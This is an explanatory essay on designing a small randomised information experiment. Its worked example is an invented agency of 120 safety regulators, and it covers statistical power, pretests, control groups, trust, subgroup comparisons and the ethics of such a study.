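Some experiments on officials had hundreds or thousands of participants, but many agencies employ far fewer people. Suppose a workplace safety agency has 120 regulators, and many of them are convinced that surprise inspections prevent more injuries than announced ones. A review of trials finds no difference. The agency wants to know whether the review would persuade its regulators or make them more attached to surprise inspections. A researcher therefore gives the review to 60 of them, chosen at random, and uses the other 60 as a control group. (The agency, the review and all figures about them are invented.)

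Economists often run information experiments, and *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews them and gives advice on measuring beliefs, presenting information and handling participants who guess the study's purpose. Most of these experiments aim to detect persuasion. Detecting a boomerang needs the same precautions, but the effect may be smaller and the researcher has more ways to produce a false one.

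### One claim and one main outcome

"Surprise inspections work better" is too vague to test. One regulator may take it to mean that they uncover more violations, and another that they prevent more injuries. If the review covers only injuries, the first regulator can accept all of it and still agree with the statement, perhaps more strongly after thinking about violations. A better statement is "A factory has fewer injuries in the two years after a surprise inspection than it would have had after an announced one." The researcher can ask regulators how likely this is to be true, from 0 to 100.

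When the evidence is a number, the researcher also needs each person's own numerical estimate from before the message to know which direction counts as moving toward the evidence. Suppose the review had found that surprise inspections prevent 5% more injuries. A regulator who had guessed 20% should lower the estimate, and one who had guessed zero should raise it. Haaland and colleagues make this point about a question on whether the immigrant population is "high" or "low".

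The researcher also has to choose whether to measure belief, attitude or action. The belief is the statement about injuries, the attitude might be whether the agency should keep most of its inspections unannounced, and the action might be signing up for a trial of announced visits. A regulator could accept the review and still prefer unannounced inspections because they catch employers who hide dangerous machinery.

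All three are worth measuring, but the researcher should name one main outcome before collecting data. If the review has no effect, testing three independent outcomes raises the chance of a false boomerang from 2.5% to about 7%. Belief is the natural choice because the review is about a fact. An agency that cares mainly about whether regulators will take part in the trial should choose the action instead, although it will be harder to measure precisely.

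### What 60 people per group can detect

An experiment's power is the chance that it will produce a significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people required is approximately:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect² ≈ 15.7 / effect²

The effect is measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 392 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 requires 1,568. An effect of 0.1 is the usual persuasive effect Coppock reports, and about the size of the boomerang Bail found among Republicans invited to follow a liberal Twitter account.

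With 60 regulators per group, the smallest effect the experiment can reliably detect is √(15.7/60), or about 0.51 standard deviations. Effects on a yes-or-no action are no easier to detect. If half the control group signs up for the trial of announced visits, the review would have to cut that share to about 24% before the researcher could expect to detect the drop.

The agency cannot hire more regulators for the sake of an experiment, but it can measure the ones it has more precisely. The cheapest way is a pretest, which asks the same question before anyone reads anything. Regulators who were sure about surprise inspections beforehand will mostly still be fairly sure afterwards, and the researcher can subtract this predictable part of their answers from the noise. If the pretest and the outcome have a correlation of r, then:

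people per group ≈ 15.7 × (1 − r²) / effect²

| Correlation of pretest with outcome | Smallest effect detectable with 60 per group | People per group to detect 0.2 | People per group to detect 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretest | 0.51 | 392 | 1,568 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 294 | 1,176 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 141 | 564 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 74 | 298 |

These gains depend on including the pretest as a variable in a regression. Many researchers instead subtract the first answer from the second, which replaces 1 − r² in the formula with 2 × (1 − r). At a correlation of 0.8 this makes little difference (0.40 instead of 0.36). At 0.5 subtracting is no better than having no pretest, and below 0.5 it is worse.

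A correlation of 0.8 requires a reliable measure. A single question with a test-retest reliability of 0.70, the usual minimum, would lower the detectable effect only to about 0.37. Four questions with a reliability of 0.50 each would have a combined reliability of 0.80, by the formula given earlier.

The pretest also lets the researcher balance the groups' starting beliefs. With 60 people per group, simple random assignment would leave those beliefs at least 0.2 standard deviations apart in about a quarter of experiments. The researcher can prevent this by ranking the regulators by their pretest answers, pairing neighbours in the ranking, and tossing a coin within each pair to decide who reads the review.

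### Does asking beforehand change the result?

Many researchers avoid pretests because they fear that people will stick to the answer they have just given or work out what the study is about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs with and without repeated questions in six studies. The results were usually the same, and the repeated questions made them much more precise.

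In a much larger test, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six well-known political experiments with 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether people answered the outcome question once or twice. In one experiment, some participants learned that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget, which raised support for it. Across the six experiments, asking twice shrank effects by about 20% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%) and roughly halved the standard errors. A later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, still recommends asking twice in many cases.

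The pretest is clearly worth including for the 120 regulators. If it shrinks effects by a fifth, a true boomerang of 0.38 standard deviations would look like 0.31, which the experiment can just detect. Without a pretest, the boomerang would have to be 0.51 to be detected. In very large samples, a design without a pretest becomes more accurate, because adding participants reduces random error but not the shrinkage. For a true effect of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8 between pretest and posttest, this happens at about 800 people per group.

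Shrinkage pulls results toward zero, so it should hide boomerangs rather than create them. But Jordan and colleagues' experiments all moved people in the expected direction, so they can't show how a pretest affects a boomerang. Regulators who have just put an opinion in writing might defend it harder. One precaution is to ask the pretest question two or three weeks before the experiment, in a general staff survey. Jordan and colleagues found that adding questions between the two measurements slightly increased the shrinkage, but their gaps lasted minutes, not weeks.

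A pretest is less suitable for studying familiarity backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that asking about a false claim beforehand makes it more familiar, so such a study may do better with a single measurement and a larger sample.

Asking regulators afterwards whether the review changed their minds is a poor substitute for a pretest, because people often misreport how their views changed. In Jordan and colleagues' data, people gave a different answer the second time in about 30% of cases. They correctly reported the direction of the change in only 39% of those cases, said their view had stayed the same in half, and reported moving in the opposite direction in 11%. These errors are further reason to doubt the self-reported polarisation in the 1979 death penalty study.

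### Why not use everybody twice?

Having every regulator read both texts would provide two measurements per person, which helps when there are so few of them. Half would read the review first and half would start with an unrelated article, and the researcher would measure belief after each text. But regulators who read the review first would still remember it when they read the unrelated article, so it could affect their second measurement.

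Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what this does to the result:

estimate from both rounds = true effect + carryover gap / 2

The carryover gap is the lasting effect of the unrelated article minus the lasting effect of the review. Suppose the review produces a boomerang of 0.4 standard deviations, all of which lasts into the second round, and the article has no effect. The gap is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, and the estimate is 0.4 + (−0.4)/2 = 0.2, which is half the true boomerang.

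Some researchers test for a carryover gap and combine the rounds only if they find none. Liu and Zhang argue against this because the test has low power. In one published experiment with 453 people, the smallest detectable treatment effect was 0.20 points on a three-point scale, while the smallest detectable carryover gap was 0.34 points. Choosing the analysis based on the test result also makes the reported uncertainty too small. With figures from the same experiment, the procedure's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 92% of the time when there was no gap, and as little as 43% of the time when there was one.

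Liu and Zhang still favour using both rounds when researchers can justify the assumption that the gap is small, and they advise reporting how large a gap would overturn the conclusion. That assumption is reasonable when the two conditions are different wordings of a question, but it is hard to justify for evidence, which people are supposed to remember. The first round alone is a valid experiment, and for the regulators it is the part to rely on.

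### What the control group should read

The control group could read nothing, an unrelated text or evidence for the opposite conclusion, and each choice answers a different question:

| Control group reads | What the comparison measures | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The effect of receiving the review at all | The review group also spends more time and effort, so tiredness or irritation could look like a boomerang |
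| An unrelated text of similar length | The effect of the review's subject and content | Merely thinking about inspections could change some answers |
| Evidence that surprise inspections work better | The difference between two opposing messages | It cannot show whether either message moved people away from its own conclusion |

Haaland and colleagues see advantages in giving both groups information on the same topic, since both then pay attention to it. But opposite evidence is the wrong choice as the only control in an experiment meant to detect a boomerang. Suppose regulators rate the advantage of surprise inspections at 6.0 out of 10 if they read nothing, 6.3 if they read the review, and 7.0 if they read evidence for surprise inspections. The review group's rating is 0.7 points lower than that of the group that read the supporting evidence, so the review seems to have persuaded them,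 although it has boomeranged by 0.3 points compared with reading nothing.

A researcher could include all three groups, but with 40 regulators in each, the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.31 to 0.38 even with a good pretest. The unrelated text is therefore the best single control here. The pretest removes part of that text's weakness because it has already made both groups think about inspections.

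If the control group reads an unrelated review, such as one on whether safety posters prevent accidents, and everyone answers questions on both topics, each group serves as the control for the other. The agency then gets two experiments from the same 120 people, as long as reading about posters doesn't change anyone's view of inspections.

Regulators in the review group may also tell colleagues in the control group about the review, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Collecting all the answers in a single session prevents this on the first day but not at a later follow-up. Assigning whole offices to the review or the control text reduces the problem but makes the estimate much less precise, because people in the same office tend to think alike. If there are 12 offices of 10 people and a tenth of the variation in belief is between offices, the 120 regulators provide only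 about as much information as 63 independent people, and the smallest detectable effect without a pretest rises from 0.51 to 0.70.

### Source, tone and strength of evidence

Hostile wording, weak arguments and a distrusted source have each been suggested as causes of a boomerang, but varying several of them in one experiment makes the groups small. Two sources and two tones require four versions of the review, and adding a control group leaves 24 regulators in each of the five groups. Each comparison with the control group could then detect only effects of at least about 0.81 standard deviations, or 0.48 with a good pretest.

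The agency should instead test the version it would send. That version would name the institute that wrote the review, describe the trials and their size, and leave the decision to the reader. A few retired regulators can check whether a draft is clear and whether any of it sounds like an order. To find out whether a blunt memo from the director would do worse, the agency needs three groups (the memo, the neutral version and the control text), because comparing the memo only with the neutral version cannot show a boomerang.

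Stronger claims do not necessarily make a better test. Haaland and colleagues note that information needs to differ enough from people's beliefs to change them, but that people may find it less credible if it is too extreme. For example, experienced regulators might dismiss a review that found announced inspections twice as effective.

The researcher should measure trust in the institute before anyone reads the review, by asking how likely the institute would be to report no difference if surprise inspections were better, and how likely if they were not. Measuring trust afterwards can produce a false boomerang, because the review may change who distrusts the institute. Suppose 20 people in each group distrust it from the start and rate the advantage of surprise inspections at 7 out of 10 on average. In the review group, 15 strong believers in surprise inspections, who average 9, also come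 to distrust the institute after reading its conclusion. The distrustful people in the review group now average (20 × 7 + 15 × 9) / 35, or about 7.9, compared with 7 in the control group. The review seems to have backfired by 0.9 points among people who distrust the institute, even though nobody's belief about inspections has changed.

Another design removes the question of trust by telling participants exactly how reliable the message is. Suppose the agency's records show whether injuries were lower after last year's surprise inspections. Regulators learn that a computer has a 75% chance of reporting the correct answer and will otherwise report the opposite. For someone who was 60% sure that injuries were lower, a message that they were not lower should reduce the odds from 1.5 to 0.5, a probability of 33%. Anyone who rises above 60% has clearly moved the wrong way. Haaland and colleagues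 caution that this design is artificial and leaves more room for motivated reasoning. It is better suited to studying how people reason than to testing a real message.

### Guessing the aim, and the order of questions

Participants who guess the researcher's aim would usually make a message look more persuasive than it is. But regulators who suspect that their managers want to abolish surprise inspections might do the opposite if they see the survey as a chance to object.

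Haaland and colleagues describe a way to measure this problem, which de Quidt and colleagues proposed in 2018. The researcher tells some participants outright how the researchers expect them to answer and measures how far their answers shift. The shifts have been fairly modest in online surveys. Using this method on the 120 regulators would take up too many of them, but the researcher could try it on regulators from another agency. In the experiment itself, the researcher can use neutral instructions and anonymous answers, which require no extra participants. An outside university should collect the answers, and the regulators should know that their managers will never see them.

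Paying people for accurate answers can help separate what they believe from what they want to be seen saying. Such payments have narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to questions such as the unemployment rate, although other studies found no such effect. The agency could offer a small prize for the best forecast of next year's injury figures after each kind of inspection. A regulator who rates surprise inspections higher after reading the review, but does not lower the injury forecast for them, may be expressing loyalty to the practice more than a stronger belief in it.

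The questionnaire can use a different scale from the review's and include one question that doesn't require a numerical answer, to keep regulators from repeating a figure they have just read.

The order of the questions matters too, because answering one can change the answer to the next. If the questionnaire begins by asking whether the agency should keep surprise inspections, a regulator who says yes may then rate them as more effective to justify that answer. The main question should therefore come right after the reading, followed by questions about attitude, action and opinions of the review. Randomising the order would test whether it matters, but an experiment with 120 people could detect only a very large order effect.

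For the same reason, the researcher shouldn't ask regulators what they think halfway through the review, as the 1979 death penalty study did with its students. Someone who has just written down a first reaction may read the rest in order to defend it, and the experiment would then measure the effect of asking as well as the effect of the evidence.

### Several questions and a second occasion

Haaland and colleagues suggest measuring an important belief with a rating in words, a single number and a set of probabilities. For the regulators, these could be agreement with the statement about injuries, an estimate of how many injuries each type of inspection prevents, and the probabilities they assign to several possible differences between the two types. Converting the three measures to the same scale and averaging them reduces random error, though long lists of difficult questions make people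 careless or drive them away. Most people find probabilities the hardest, but regulators who assess risk for a living should manage them.

Asking the same questions again a few weeks later can separate a lasting change in belief from a temporary one. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* is a good model. Participants rated their belief in false claims about cancer, read a correction in one of two formats or no correction, and then rated the claims again. A second experiment added a two-week delay. Corrections worked equally well whether the myth came between two statements of the facts or before them, which suggests that having a clear correction matters more than following the order recommended in the 2020 debunking handbook.

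The delay could also help the regulators identify the cause of a boomerang. If belief in surprise inspections rises on the day and returns to normal three weeks later, annoyance is a likely explanation. A familiarity backfire would appear only after people have forgotten the details.

Dropout weakens the second round. If 15 people in each group don't reply, the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.31 to 0.35, which is tolerable. Dropout is a bigger problem when people leave for reasons connected to the review. If the angriest readers ignore the follow-up, the rest will look persuaded. The researcher can check whether the groups lost different numbers of people and whether those who left held stronger views at the start. The result from the first day, when nearly everyone answers, should therefore remain the main one.

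### The price of comparing subgroups

The agency might expect the review to persuade newer regulators but boomerang among those who have spent decades doing surprise inspections. Testing this requires estimating the review's effect on each of these subgroups and comparing the two. If half of each group is experienced, each estimate compares 30 people who read the review with 30 who did not. Without a pretest, the standard error of each effect, in standard deviations, is √(2/30) = 0.26. The standard error of the difference between the effects is √(0.26² + 0.26²) = 0.37, twice the standard error of the effect in the whole sample, √(2/60) = 0.18.

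The smallest detectable difference between the subgroups is therefore twice as large, at 1.02 standard deviations, or 0.61 with a good pretest. Precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference between subgroups takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Detecting a difference of 0.2 without a pretest would require 1,568 people per group, or 3,136 in total. If experienced regulators are only a quarter of the staff, the required sample is even larger.

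A significant effect in one subgroup and no significant effect in the other doesn't show that the subgroups differ. Suppose that, with a good pretest, the review raises belief by 0.50 standard deviations among experienced regulators and lowers it by 0.05 among newer ones. The first effect is significant, with a confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.80, and the second is not. The difference of 0.55 has an interval from about 0.12 to 0.98, so the subgroups probably do differ. If the effect among newer regulators were +0.10 instead, it would still not be significant, but the difference would be 0.40, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.83. The claim that only experienced regulators boomerang would then be unproven.

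The agency can reasonably test one subgroup comparison, with experience defined beforehand, for instance as ten or more years on the job.

### A decision rule for each result

Before collecting data, the researcher and the agency should agree on the smallest boomerang that would change what the agency does. Suppose they choose 0.2 standard deviations. With a good pretest, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.21 to either side of the estimate. The agency will then read the main result as follows, with positive figures meaning that belief in surprise inspections has risen compared with the control group:

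| Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.14 | The review persuaded regulators on average |
| −0.05 | −0.26 to +0.16 | No clear effect, but a boomerang of 0.2 or more is unlikely |
| +0.05 | −0.16 to +0.26 | No clear effect, and a boomerang of 0.2 is still possible |
| +0.35 | +0.14 to +0.56 | The review boomeranged on average |

The two middle rows are the most likely outcomes. Researchers often report both as "no backfire", but only the first rules out a boomerang of the agreed size. If the review has no effect, an experiment of this size will rule out a boomerang of 0.2 only about 45% of the time. If the review produces a boomerang of 0.1, the experiment has about a 15% chance of detecting it as significant. The agency could persuade other agencies to run the same experiment. Together, five experiments with 120 regulators each would narrow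 the interval to about 0.10 on either side.

If the review persuades people on average, the researcher should also check whether a larger share of readers than of the control group ended up at the top of the scale, since the review may have strengthened the belief in a minority. If belief falls but support for surprise inspections rises, regulators seem to have accepted the finding and thought of other reasons for the practice. The agency should then address those reasons instead of sending more evidence about injuries.

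If the experiment finds a significant boomerang, the agency should compare each group's beliefs with its pretest. If belief rose among the readers and held steady in the control group, the review is the most likely cause. If the readers' belief stayed the same and the control group's fell, the unrelated text or chance may have lowered it. In both cases the agency would be unwise to send the review as it stands, and it should repeat the experiment before telling anyone else that evidence strengthens regulators' existing beliefs. The earlier answers about trust can suggest what to change, such as the institute named on the review.

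### What the researcher owes the participants

An experiment designed to detect a boomerang may cause one. This is unlikely to harm anyone if the participant is a student, but a regulator whose opinion about inspections becomes slightly stronger may soon act on it, affecting factory workers who never agreed to take part. This is a reason to use only true evidence with officials, even though invented studies are easier to control.

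If the researcher uses an invented study, they must tell participants the truth on the same day. This makes a delayed test of the invented evidence impossible, but otherwise regulators would plan inspections for three weeks based on an invented finding. A single line saying that the study was fictional is not enough, since corrections tend to remove only part of a false claim's influence. The researcher should explain what was invented, say what the real evidence shows, and ask the main question again to check that the explanation worked.

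When the evidence is true, the main risk is that some participants will hold a mistaken view more firmly. At the start, the researcher can tell them that the study is about how people respond to research on inspections, without revealing which answer would count as a boomerang. Afterwards, all participants, including the control group, should receive the full review and a chance to ask questions of someone who knows the trials. If the main result is a boomerang, the agency should tell the regulators and try a different way of presenting the evidence.

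Regulators also need protection from their employer. They should be able to refuse to take part without their managers knowing, which is harder to guarantee in an agency of 120 people than in an online panel. People in small subgroups can be identified even from anonymous data. If only three regulators in the northern office have more than 20 years' experience, a table of answers by office and experience would reveal their opinions to their colleagues, so the researcher should not give the agency such a table.
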